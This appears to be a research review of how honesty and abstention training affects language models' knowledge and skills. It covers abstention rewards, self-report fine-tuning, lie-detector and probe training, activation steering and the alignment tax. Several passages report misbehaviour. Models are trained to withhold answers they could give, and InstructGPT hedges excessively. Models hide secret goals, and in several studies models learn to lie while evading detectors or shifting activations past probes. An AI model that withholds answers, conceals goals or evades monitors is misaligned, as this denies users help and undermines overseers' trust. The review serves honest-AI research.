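Two things work against this. When a group contains only right answers and abstentions, every reply gets a reward of 1, so training doesn't favor either. The objective also penalizes moving away from the original model's behavior, which encourages the model to keep the right answers it already gives. When Chen and colleagues made that penalty too weak, the model got its reward by giving short, uninformative replies.

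The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on PopQA, which asks about obscure facts, and GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Chen and colleagues published error rates, abstention rates and accuracy on attempted questions. The other free-answer figures follow from those three.

| | PopQA, before → after | GPQA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, when it may abstain | 71.2% → 26.8% | 50.0% → 28.3% |
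| Abstained | 8.4% → 55.2% | 1.2% → 27.5% |
| Right, when it may abstain | 20.4% → 18.0% | 48.8% → 44.2% |
| Right, when it must answer | 20.2% → 20.6% | 48.2% → 48.8% |

When the model could decline to answer, its accuracy fell by 2.4 and 4.6 points on the two tests, a loss of about a tenth of its right answers on each. Its accuracy didn't fall when it had to answer, so it was withholding answers it could still give. But few of its abstentions were on questions it would have got right. On PopQA, it declined 55.2% of questions, and forcing it to answer them added only 2.6 points, so it would have got about one in twenty of them right.

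Chen and colleagues stopped training if the score on any of ten benchmarks, including the two forced tests, dropped by more than 10%. That rule guards against large losses, but it can't explain scores that rose slightly. The average over all ten rose from 61.6 to 62.2 for the 8B model and fell from 58.7 to 58.2 for a 4B version. In biographies, the 8B model's average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

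Repeating a question after a model abstains can serve as a gentler version of the forced test. Mohamadi and colleagues' λ = 1 model solved 77.5% of the logic puzzles and abstained on 19.5%. When they repeated the question after each abstention, up to 64 times, it solved 92.5% and abstained on 0.5%, so it could still solve many of the puzzles it had declined. The model trained without a penalty solved about 84% in one attempt, but this comparison doesn't show that abstention training improved puzzle-solving, because extra attempts help ordinary models too. On MATH, the model without a penalty reached 91.1% with a vote over 16 answers, while the λ = 1 model reached 90.3% with repeated asking.

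### Making a model act on its own doubts

Training a model to say "I don't know" brings a large gain for the smallest loss of right answers when the questions lack necessary information. Kirichenko and colleagues found with AbstentionBench that reasoning models often mention the missing information in their written reasoning and then answer anyway. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained Qwen3 models to stop doing this, using a single problem about the cost of a 36-minute phone call whose price drops to $0.20 a minute after 16 minutes. The problem doesn't give the price of the first 16 minutes.

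The method uses two copies of the model. The first gets the problem and a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if it isn't. The second gets only the problem and generates 32 answers. Training then moves the second copy's probabilities for each next word towards those of the first. This uses no reward and needs no answer key. Li and Gu repeated the process ten times.

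They then tested Qwen3-4B without the instruction on 744 questions in maths, history and science. Its success on unanswerable questions rose from 47.0% to 86.1%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 90.6% to 87.1%, a loss of 12 questions out of 340. False abstentions rose from none to 11 (3.2%), which accounts for almost the entire loss. The 8B model showed a similar pattern, losing 3.0 points on answerable questions. The 1.7B model did best after four updates and then got worse, which suggests that training should stop earlier for small models.

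Controls support the idea that the missing information caused the improvement. When Li and Gu put the missing sentence back and trained on the solvable version, success on unanswerable questions stayed at 45.8%. The effect on answerable questions varied a lot with the choice of training problem. Some other unanswerable problems lowered accuracy on answerable questions by as much as 10 points, and false abstention explained only about two thirds of that drop. Training on a request to answer "a general question", with no question supplied, did not lower that accuracy and raised success on unanswerable questions to 76.2%. The phone problem gave the best overall score of any single example they reported, so a developer should expect a worse result from an arbitrarily chosen problem.

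Li and Gu also looked at why ten training updates on the phone bill problem leave arithmetic intact. They compared gradients, the directions in which training changes the parameters, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The phone bill gradient had a similarity of 0.81 with the gradient from a batch of other unanswerable problems, but only 0.05 with the gradient for solving ordinary problems. It was also highly concentrated, with a single direction accounting for about two thirds of its squared size in a typical weight matrix.

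These measurements describe only the start of training, and direction alone doesn't predict whether training will help. The solvable version of the phone problem had a similarity of 0.52 with the unanswerable batch, yet training on it had no benefit.

Most of the improvement came from the 4B model answering less often when its reasoning had already identified missing information. Before training, its reasoning pointed out the missing information in 316 of the 404 unanswerable questions, but the model still gave an unsupported answer to 135 of those 316. After training, it pointed out the missing information in 356 questions and gave an unsupported answer to 16 of them. Probes that detected missing information from the original model's internal activity worked about as well on the trained model, with an AUROC of 0.957 before training and 0.955 after.

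That also limits the method, which Li and Gu say wouldn't help where neither the model nor its prompted copy detects a problem. A missing price is visible in the question, but the model may register no uncertainty when it recalls somebody's birthday wrongly. Even here, more updates led to more false abstentions on hard science questions, where the model may have treated its own lack of knowledge as missing information in the question.

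### What each abstention costs

On tests where every question has an answer, we can compare the methods by how many right answers they lose for every 100 abstentions they add. If a model declined questions at random, this number would equal the percentage of questions it previously got right. The table compares each method with the same model trained only to be right, except for Binary RAR, which it compares with the original model.

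| Training | Test | Right answers | Abstentions | Right answers lost per 100 added abstentions | If declining at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced Hesitation, λ = 1 | MATH | 88.6% → 87.6% | 0% → 6% | 16 | 89 |
| Reinforced Hesitation, λ = 10 | MATH | 88.6% → 62.9% | 0% → 34% | 75 | 89 |
| TruthRL | Natural Questions | 56.3% → 34.9% | 0% → 54% | 40 | 56 |
| KARL | Natural Questions | 56.3% → 42.7% | 0% → 41% | 33 | 56 |
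| Fixed refusal reward of 0.2 | Search questions | 55.2% → 48.8% | 1% → 24% | 28 | 56 |
| Zhang and colleagues' adjusted reward | Search questions | 55.2% → 52.9% | 1% → 19% | 13 | 56 |
| Binary RAR | GPQA | 48.8% → 44.2% | 1% → 28% | 18 | 49 |
| Binary RAR | PopQA | 20.4% → 18.0% | 8% → 55% | 5 | 22 |

Every method did better than chance, so all of these models could partly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. As the threshold rises, more right answers are lost per abstention, because a model first withholds the answers most likely to be wrong, then ones that are probably right. This explains the difference between the two Reinforced Hesitation models. It also makes comparisons between tests unfair. On PopQA, few right answers were lost per abstention partly because the model could answer so few of the questions correctly to begin with.

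KARL's advantage over TruthRL seems to come mostly from a lower threshold for answering. It gave 7.8 percentage points more right answers than TruthRL and 5.2 points more wrong ones, so about 60% of the extra answers were right. A single model could produce both results by being more or less cautious. TruthRL's reward favors answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so by that standard it abstained too often.

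Zhang and colleagues' adjusted reward appears to improve the sorting itself. It left almost the same share of wrong answers as the fixed reward of 0.2 (27.9% versus 27.3%), but its share of right answers was 4.1 percentage points higher. A different threshold can't explain that difference, though run-to-run noise could explain some of it.

On tests with unanswerable questions, the gap between how often a model declines those and how often it declines answerable ones roughly measures how well it tells the two apart. Li and Gu's training raised the gap from 47 to 83 points on Qwen3-4B. Abstain-R1's raised it from 52 to 61 when both models used the same prompt. For Trust-Align 3B the gap stayed at about 33 points, and for the 7B version it fell from about 53 to 32. Those two models declined far more questions without getting any better at telling the two kinds apart, which is why they lost so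 many right answers.

If a model gives fewer right answers only because its threshold for answering is higher, lowering the threshold should recover them, but nobody has found a simple way to let users set it. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of the time that each error carried a penalty of up to 100 points, and most of them still abstained on fewer than 1% of questions. They also trained one model on MATH with a range of penalties, stating the current penalty in each prompt. Its abstention rate differed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 across models trained separately for each penalty. For now, the developer largely decides during training how many right answers a model will withhold.

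## Does training a model not to lie damage what it knows?

Training a model to admit falsehoods can make it produce more of them. In the best-studied case, the extra wrong answers look like a habit learned from the training examples rather than lost knowledge. Some other methods discourage lying without giving the model practice at it, and these have lowered general test scores less.

### Teaching a model to admit false answers

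Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) introduced a method called self-report fine-tuning in *Spilling the Beans*. They used GPT-4.1 to write 385 school-level factual questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. From each question they made two short dialogues, one in which the assistant gives the right answer and one in which it gives the wrong answer. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies truthfully. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on both of the assistant's replies in these 770 dialogues, so the model learned to give a false answer about half the time, as well as to admit that it was false.

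They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden instruction to pursue a second goal and keep it secret. After each task, they asked whether it had a secret goal. They scored the replies with F1, which here combines the share of hidden goals that the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0 because it always denied having such a goal. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98 and almost never admitted to a goal it didn't have. When asked for details, it revealed between 28% and 100% of them, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. The training dialogues contained no secrets and no long tasks, so the habit of admitting things carried over to tasks very different from the training.

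Some of these confessions may reflect weaker obedience to the system prompt, which told the model to keep its goal secret. Li and colleagues wrote 247 prompts in which the user asks for something the system prompt forbids. GPT-4.1 followed the system prompt in 72% of them before the training and 61% after. The researchers doubt that weaker obedience is the main cause, and an 11-point drop does look too small to explain a change from never confessing to nearly always confessing.

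The model's success at the hidden goals didn't change significantly, but with only 20 runs per task and condition, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 points. The model also did about as well as before on three hard tests of science, competition maths and expert knowledge, as long as the prompt told it to reason step by step. Without that instruction, it often gave short answers like those in its training dialogues and scored lower.

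But on 400 new questions of the kind used in training, the fine-tuned model gave false answers 39% of the time.

### Supplied falsehoods and the model's own mistakes

In August 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li published a follow-up that tried to remove this side effect. They asked GPT-4.1 each MMLU-Pro question ten times and kept the questions it got right between 40% and 80% of the time. They then built two sets of training dialogues with the same questions, wording and number of examples. The only difference was the wrong answer, which was an option GPT-4.1 had never chosen in one set and one of its own wrong answers in the other.

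They measured the damage with SimpleQA questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly. To measure honesty under pressure, they took 100 new MMLU-Pro questions and inserted a right or wrong answer as if the model had given it. The system prompt told the model to argue for the answer and conceal any mistake. They then asked the model whether the answer was true. The last column of the table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the model confessed after a wrong answer than after a right one.

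| Model | Wrong on questions GPT-4.1 had answered correctly | Confession gap under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no further training | 9% | about 5 |
| Trained on its own mistakes | 11% | 5 |
| Trained on supplied falsehoods | 48% | 48 |
| Li and colleagues' original recipe | 43% | – |

The untrained model's 9% probably reflects variation between attempts, since a model may get a question right once and wrong the next time. The 48% is close to what full imitation of the training data would produce. A model that answered half the questions falsely and otherwise did as well as GPT-4.1 would get about 55% wrong.

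Training the model on its own mistakes left its factual knowledge almost intact, but the honesty it learned carried over to new situations far less than the honesty learned from supplied falsehoods. Without pressure, every version confessed reliably. When the system prompt told the model only to defend its answer, the untrained model stopped confessing, but both trained versions continued. When the prompt also told it to conceal its mistakes, only the version trained on supplied falsehoods kept confessing. The gap was wider on long tasks with hidden instructions, which are further from the training data. On these tasks, the version trained on supplied falsehoods scored close to the maximum for admitting its hidden goal and was the only one that reliably described the goal when asked open-ended questions.

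Chaurasia and colleagues call this a negative result. They conclude that the original recipe is suitable for auditing a model but not for training one that people will use.

These results come from one model and mostly from one random seed. The difference between 11% and 48% is much larger than the variation between seeds that Kirouane and Petrocheilos found in their own experiments, and the original recipe's 43% supports it. But the two columns may not describe exactly the same trained models, because Chaurasia and colleagues trained each version in both multiple-choice and free-answer formats and used the free-answer models for the factual test.

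### Two explanations that failed

The obvious explanation is that the model believes its wrong answers, so training it to call them false doesn't teach it to report what it believes. An experiment by Li and colleagues makes this plausible. They chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same answer. In one set of dialogues, the assistant's admissions followed the answer key, so it called its own usual answer false. Training on these mostly removed the carry-over to hidden goals. In another set, the assistant called its own wrong answer true and the right answer false. Training on these restored much of the carry-over, even though the admissions were factually wrong.

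Chaurasia and colleagues tested the explanation by building two sets of dialogues, matched for difficulty, from GPT-4.1's own mistakes. GPT-4.1 had given the wrong answer about 13% of the time on average in one set and about 65% in the other. If belief were the problem, the 13% set should have worked better, because its mistakes were more weakly held. The two resulting models did about equally well at admitting hidden goals, and both did far worse than the model trained on supplied falsehoods.

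This doesn't completely rule out belief as the explanation. A model that gives an answer 13% of the time is still somewhat inclined towards it, whereas GPT-4.1 had never given the supplied falsehoods. The effect might depend on whether the model gives an answer any credence, rather than on how much. The experiment was also small and used only one test of honesty.

Their other explanation was that the model had learned only to disown whatever it had just said, so it would reject its own wrong answers but not other people's. To test this, they asked each model whether wrong answers of both kinds were correct. Both models rejected 89% of the answers that GPT-4.1 would never give. The model trained on its own mistakes rejected 47% of its own wrong answers, compared with 27% for the other model. It was therefore better at spotting its own errors and just as good at spotting other people's, yet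 its honesty carried over less.

Chaurasia and colleagues now suspect that the model carries over a tendency to give reports that match its beliefs. That fits the experiment with the very hard questions. It is harder to reconcile with their belief test, in which a fivefold difference in how often the model gave the wrong answer had almost no effect. GPT-4.1 is a closed model, so they couldn't look for an answer in its internal activity.

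### Honesty or practice at being wrong?

The factual damage seems to come from practice at giving false answers. The model trained on its own mistakes also learned to admit them, and it made hardly more errors than GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in how often models followed the system prompt when they trained on each half of the dialogue separately. A model that learned only to give the false answers followed it less often, while one that learned only the admissions, with the false answers already in the dialogue, followed it about as often as before.

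Unfortunately, the practice is also what makes the honesty carry over. The model that learned only the admissions was much worse at admitting hidden goals on two of the four tasks and revealed no details on any of the four.

Li and colleagues suggest a reason. When they trained a model only to give false answers, the accuracy of its later self-reports fell from 99% to 72% (guessing would give 50%). Admission training then has more to correct, so it changes the model more and the effect may spread further. The size of the change could also explain the weak carry-over in the follow-up. GPT-4.1 already got the selected questions wrong between 20% and 60% of the time, so training it to imitate its own mistakes would hardly change its behavior. Training it on supplied falsehoods changes it a lot, which could explain both the damage and the wider honesty. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

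One of Li and colleagues' variants may avoid part of the problem. They trained only on the admissions and, in dialogues with a false answer, added a system prompt telling the model to answer falsely. This brought back some of the carry-over. Because the model never learned to give false answers by itself, it would probably keep its factual knowledge, which makes this variant a good candidate for the SimpleQA test.

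The original training method doesn't appear to erase knowledge. Li and colleagues' model gave false answers to 39% of new questions, but when they prefilled its reply with a right or wrong answer and asked whether that answer was true, it was correct 96% of the time. It couldn't do this if training had erased the facts, so it learned to give answers that contradict the knowledge it retained. Its first answer is therefore dishonest, and it is honest only when asked about that answer afterwards. The same is probably true of the 48% in the follow-up. The difference is small for a user who asks only one question, because the answer is wrong whether the model lost the knowledge or kept it.

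Developers can avoid this damage by keeping the honest model separate from the one that does the work. Li and colleagues had the original GPT-4.1 do the tasks, then gave the transcripts to the fine-tuned model and questioned it as if it had done them. F1 on the main question fell from 0.98 to 0.90. The fine-tuned model was also more easily thrown off when the system prompt supplied a harmless cover story to offer in place of the real goal.

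*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a similar separation within one model. The method trains an honest persona in added weights (a LoRA adapter) and switches them off while the model does its ordinary work. As with confidence trained in added weights, the model's ordinary answers stay the same, so they don't become more honest. The paper contrasts this with self-report fine-tuning and OpenAI's confessions method, which both train the weights the model uses for everything.

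### Training against a lie detector

Another approach trains the model to avoid the internal activity that accompanies lying. Developers need examples of lies to build a detector for this activity, but the model doesn't have to imitate them. The main danger is that the model learns to lie without triggering the detector.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied when this happens. In their setup, a truthful reply was worth 1 point, a lie that the detector missed was worth 2, and a lie that it caught was worth −1. If the detector catches a share *d* of all lies, the average lie earns

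2(1 − *d*) − *d* = 2 − 3*d*

This is more than 1 only when *d* is below one third, so a detector that catches half of all lies makes lying a bad choice on average. But a model that learns which lies get through can still earn 2 points for each one. With reinforcement learning, some models ended up lying in more than 85% of their replies while evading the detector. Others became honest when the detector caught enough lies or when a penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Training on a fixed set of replies, which gave the model less room to explore, kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic detection rates.

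*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* refits its dishonesty probes after each training update to try to stop the model from evading them. At each step, Qwen3-14B writes replies, some to prompts that tell it to deceive. The probes score every token, and the training penalises tokens that look dishonest. The penalty stops once a token scores as clearly honest. A second penalty discourages changes in how the model responds to ordinary requests, which is probably a large part of why it keeps its other skills.

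Refitting the probes matters a great deal. When the researchers left them fixed in a parallel experiment on harmful requests, the penalty fell to zero but the models kept complying with the requests. The models' internal activity had shifted just far enough to cross the probes' boundary, and harmful and harmless replies were still as easy to tell apart as before. With refitted probes, the models' behavior changed.

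MASK tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. The honesty score on this test rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, to 0.70 with a group of non-linear probes, and to 0.75 with a group of linear ones. For each method, the score is from the most honest version of the model that kept at least 95% of the original's average score on general tests.

Picking the best version probably inflates the honesty figures too. The test had only 100 prompts, so each score has a standard error of about 5 points. Noise of that size can't produce a 28-point gain, but it could account for much of the difference between the three detectors. The general tests were also small, with 485 questions in total, so their average could be off by about two points.

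The researchers also plotted honesty against general scores for the versions saved during training, which is more informative than looking at a single chosen version. The most honest version, from the linear-probe group, kept the original model's general scores. Up to that point, more honesty didn't require lower scores. The curve for that group stops at step 24, while the others continue to step 30. In the experiments on harmful requests, the researchers cut runs short when general scores fell below 80% of the original's. If they did the same here, longer training may have substantially lowered general scores.

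The gains were uneven across types of pressure. With the single probe, honesty about well-known facts rose from 0.81 to 1.00, but honesty about statistics stayed at 0.60.

Honesty training may also make a model less useful in ways that the general tests, which cover maths, general knowledge and formatting instructions, don't measure. In one MASK prompt, the user asks for a forceful article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model invented whistleblowers and a museum memo. The trained model replied that the fossil evidence is overwhelming and explained why. It was honest about the claim being tested, although it also wrote that the first skeleton was initially mislabelled as *Diplodocus*, which seems to be made up. Someone who wanted a persuasive piece for a novel or a debate class would have found the trained model less useful.

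### Steering a model as it runs

Activation steering does not change a model's weights. Researchers record the model's internal activity during honest and dishonest replies, find the direction that separates the two kinds of reply, and push the activity in the honest direction while the model writes. Switching the steering off restores the original model exactly, so any loss of capability is temporary.

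*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) applies steering across many layers, most strongly near the middle of the network. In six of seven models, this gave higher MASK honesty than either no steering or single-layer steering. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 20.8% to 38.0%. Single-layer steering sometimes reduced honesty. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it lowered the score from 27.0% to 24.4%, while multi-layer steering raised it to 33.9%. Mistral-7B was the exception, scoring 40.7% with single-layer steering and 32.9% with multi-layer steering. The paper reports no general capability scores, so its results show that steering can increase honesty but not whether it reduces capability.

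In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of steering Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B on tests of general knowledge and chat quality. The simplest method, which adds the same steering vector to the activations at every token, lowered all three scores on these tests even at the strength they had chosen as best, and the scores collapsed at higher strengths.

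The other two methods leave a token alone if its activity is already on the honest side of a boundary. They differ in how far they move the rest. One moves every dishonest-looking token to the same target, deep in honest territory. The other, which Herbster and colleagues call mirroring, moves a token in proportion to its distance from the boundary. If *m* is the boundary and *ρ* is the token's position, mirroring adds

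2*α*(*m* − *ρ*)

where *α* sets the strength. Suppose the boundary is at 0 and the fixed target is at 10. For a token at −0.1, the fixed-target method adds 10.1. Mirroring adds only 0.8 at *α* = 4, the strength they used for honesty on Llama.

On Llama, much ordinary text fell close to the boundary or slightly below it. The fixed-target method moved that text a long way unnecessarily, and general scores fell. Mirroring barely moved it and preserved capability best. On Qwen, both methods preserved capability.

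On Llama, there was a trade-off between honesty and general ability. The fixed-target method raised MASK honesty from 53.6% to 81.2% but reduced general ability, while mirroring raised honesty to 75.5% with a much smaller loss of ability. The loss came from steering text unrelated to lying, so a better boundary between text that should be steered and text that shouldn't might prevent it without reducing honesty.

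Steering does interfere with tasks that depend on deception. Herbster and colleagues had Llama play *Among Us*, a game in which a few impostors must lie to the rest of the crew. Steering only the impostors cut their win rate from 51% to 5% with the fixed target and to 20% with mirroring. By contrast, after Li and colleagues trained their model to admit its secrets, it pursued its hidden goals about as successfully as before and told the truth about them only when asked.

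## Why does fine-tuning damage unrelated skills, and does honesty training do the same?

Fine-tuning is most likely to damage unrelated skills when it makes a model write text it would rarely have written before. Most of the evidence for this explanation comes from training models to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, so applying it to honesty training is an inference. Results from honesty training mostly fit the explanation. The one large exception is that models that learn only from their own answers can still end up abstaining far too often.

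### Early evidence of an alignment tax

The prompt that Askell and colleagues tested in 2021 hurt coding only in their smaller models. They also built the prompt's effect into the weights by training a model without the prompt to match the next-word probabilities of the original model with it, a method they call context distillation. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt and the distilled version both lowered accuracy slightly, and the drop didn't clearly depend on model size. The test's format affected the scores much more.

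Heavier training did more damage. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3 by imitation (SFT) followed by RLHF. In one version, OpenAI kept training on pretraining text during RLHF. The prompts included a few worked examples, and the models had 175 billion parameters except in the last row of the table.

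| Test | GPT-3 | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning | Same, with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Truthful answers on TruthfulQA | 28% | 52% | 76% | 71% |
| Truthful answers, 1.3-billion-parameter model | 31% | 32% | 55% | 30% |

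Mixing in pretraining text recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and most of the loss on the other two skills. The SQuADv2 prompt includes an instruction to reply "Not in background" when the paragraph doesn't contain the answer, so part of the drop could be a change in when the model abstained. But mixing in pretraining text also reduced truthfulness, and the smallest model lost its entire truthfulness gain.

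InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect they caused this by telling labelers to reward humility when comparing answers. If so, the hedging is a direct side effect of training for honesty. It made the model less honest as well as less useful, because a calibrated model would be confident that the pumpkin breaks.

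Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked how a model's skills changed during fine-tuning in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They had a 3-billion-parameter model write several replies to each prompt, then fine-tuned it on the reply that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

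They then compared several remedies. The best was model averaging, which combines the weights from before the training, *θ*₀, with those from after it, *θ*:

(1 − *α*)*θ*₀ + *αθ*

A developer averages the weights of the original and trained models, choosing *α* between 0 (the original model) and 1 (the trained one). Averaging kept more skill at a given reward than nearly every other method, including stopping early and penalising changes to the weights. It also beat mixing in pretraining text on two of three tests, even when there was four times as much of that text as RLHF data, probably because the added text was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining text. But every method lost some reward. Averaging may also not work in other settings, since *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that merging two models did not reduce forgetting.

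### The safety tax on reasoning models

Fine-tuning may damage reasoning models more than other models, because their accuracy depends on writing out long reasoning before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests, and tried two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, every refusal follows the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, each refusal follows long and varied reasoning written by a larger DeepSeek model.

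| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, before reasoning training | 17% | 40% | 65% | 17% |
| s1.1-32B | 40% | 59% | 92% | 60% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13% | 35% | 49% | 1% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30% | 52% | 87% | 31% |

DirectRefusal cut average accuracy on the three tests from 63.4% to 32.5%, which is lower than before the model was trained to reason. SafeChain cut it to 56.3% but left the model giving far more harmful answers. Huang and colleagues didn't train a control model on harmless examples, so some of the loss may come from fine-tuning in general.

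Fine-tuning on SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy by 7 to 8 points in s1.1-32B and another model, but by only 1 point in a DeepSeek model from the same family as the one that wrote the examples. Huang and colleagues guessed that this was because text similar to a model's own does less damage. But the DeepSeek model also learned less from the examples, and its harmful answers fell only from 51% to 42%.

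### Training text unlike the model's own

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested that guess on the smaller s1.1-7B by having the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. Before this training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests. Training on the original DirectRefusal examples lowered the average to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten ones lowered it to 48.7%. The average safety score was nearly as high with the rewritten examples (96.3%) as with the originals (99.5%).

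Rewriting therefore recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy. It recovered less with two other sets of safety examples (21.2 of 36.7 lost points with one and 3.4 of 17.1 with the other), so unfamiliar wording can't be the whole explanation.

Xie and colleagues also varied the amount of mismatch. When they increased the number of unrewritten examples from 100 to 600, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. Accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as they rewrote a growing share of the 600 examples. The trends are clear, but the sizes of the effects are rough because the two experiments gave different figures (16.4% and 29.0%) for what appears to be the same condition. Xie and colleagues also measured mismatch partly by how much the model's answers to maths problems had changed, and a model that answers maths problems very differently will usually get more of them wrong.

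The trained models may still have some of the ability they appear to have lost. Xie and colleagues found that the models kept repeating refusal phrases from the safety examples, and attributed the large change in the maths answers to this repetition. A model that begins a maths problem with "I should not answer this question!" may still be able to solve it. Rewriting the safety examples also replaces that fixed thought with varied reasoning, and the variety could help regardless of who writes it.

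Training on a broader range of subjects doesn't reliably reduce forgetting. *CapTrack* (2026) compares post-training on legal text with post-training on general instructions and finds no consistent difference. The general data did slightly more damage to maths and reasoning, but less to the models' ability to handle differently worded prompts.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the model trains on text it generates itself. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, either by imitation or by reinforcement learning (GRPO) with a reward for right answers. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and tested older skills such as coding and general knowledge. As the new skill improved, the older ones hardly changed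 with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with imitation, most of all in the maths runs.

Their explanation uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If *p* is the original model's probability for each possible answer *y* and *q* is the trained model's, then

KL = Σ *q*(*y*) × ln(*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*))

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 60% of the time, solves it by method B 20% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 20%. Reinforcement learning can remove the wrong answers and keep the two methods in the same proportion, at 75% and 25%, which gives a divergence of 0.22 from the original model. Training the model to imitate a textbook that always uses method B also removes the wrong answers, but the divergence is 1.61, about seven times as large. Under simplifying assumptions, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning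 with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the always-right model closest to the original.

The researchers tested the explanation on a small network that had learned to recognise clothes and handwritten digits. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as a right answer for an even image. The divergence on the new task, with *p* and *q* swapped from the version above, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes, whichever training method they used. The version above explained 93%. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%. When they calculated which imitation labels were closest to the small network's original answers and trained it on those, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

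Unlike ordinary imitation, reinforcement learning also pushes the model away from wrong answers, but this seems to have little effect on forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues had the language model imitate only its own correct answers, it forgot about as little as with GRPO. When they added training against another model's wrong answers to ordinary imitation, forgetting didn't decrease. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports less forgetting when models train on their own text.

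Training a model on its own text doesn't always prevent this damage, however. Lin and colleagues' model trained only on its own replies and still lost skills, and InstructGPT lost more skills in reinforcement learning than in imitation. The type of reward may explain this. A right-or-wrong reward stops changing a model's answer to a question once that answer is reliably right, but a score for how much people like an answer can nearly always go higher, so training keeps changing the model.

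Results for safety training are mixed too. In Sun, Liu and colleagues' *SAVeR²* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 65.5% on maths, coding and knowledge tests. Training it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and a simple reward for safe answers lowered the average to 61.8%, about the same as training it to imitate safety examples (61.5%). In a 14-billion-parameter model, GRPO lowered the average by 0.9 points and imitation lowered it by 4.7.

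### Weight changes and drift penalties

The size of the weight change poorly predicts forgetting. In Shenfeld and colleagues' small network, it explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, depending on how they measured it, and changes in internal activity explained about 55%. Limiting weight changes during training can still help. When Xie and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA) on the rewritten examples, average reasoning accuracy was 59.2%, slightly above the original model's, and the safety score was 98.7%. They also used a learning rate one fifth as high, so these results may not be due to LoRA alone. In the matching run on unrewritten examples, the average safety score was identical to the original model's, which suggests that the run barely trained the model.

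Developers can instead penalise a model directly for drifting from its original answers. Even when Ouyang and colleagues made this penalty 100 times its usual strength, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT didn't recover its reading skills, and its reward fell sharply. Reinforcement learning probably didn't cause the loss at that size, because the model's score on SQuADv2, a reading test, had already fallen from 58.9 to 46.6 after imitation training, and was 48.1 after reinforcement learning.

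In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues got the opposite result when they tried to teach models a narrow task without spoiling their good behavior elsewhere. A drift penalty worked better than mixing in examples of good behavior. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Ouyang and colleagues penalised drift on the customer requests they were training on, whereas Azarbal and colleagues penalised it on examples of the behavior they wanted to keep. In both studies, the remedy that worked used text related to what the researchers wanted to protect.

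A drift penalty can also slow learning. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of fine-tuning models on harmless tasks and measured how easily users could then trick the models into giving harmful answers. They report that a drift penalty limited the increase in this weakness but also reduced gains on the task. Averaged over all amounts of maths training, however, the penalised models were the easiest of the six to trick. The choice of method hardly affected safety except in longer training runs, so a short honesty experiment may fail to show damage that appears in a full-scale one.

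### Shared internal features

Fine-tuning can damage unrelated skills because a model uses the same internal features for many tasks. In an extreme case, Azarbal and colleagues taught a small Gemma model to name a color based on a position and a word, with words from categories such as foods, animals and emotions. The model learned the rule perfectly. When they then reversed the colors for words about positive emotions only, accuracy in every other category fell to zero. Adding a few examples from another category helped, but accuracy was hardest to restore for negative emotions, the category most similar to the changed one.

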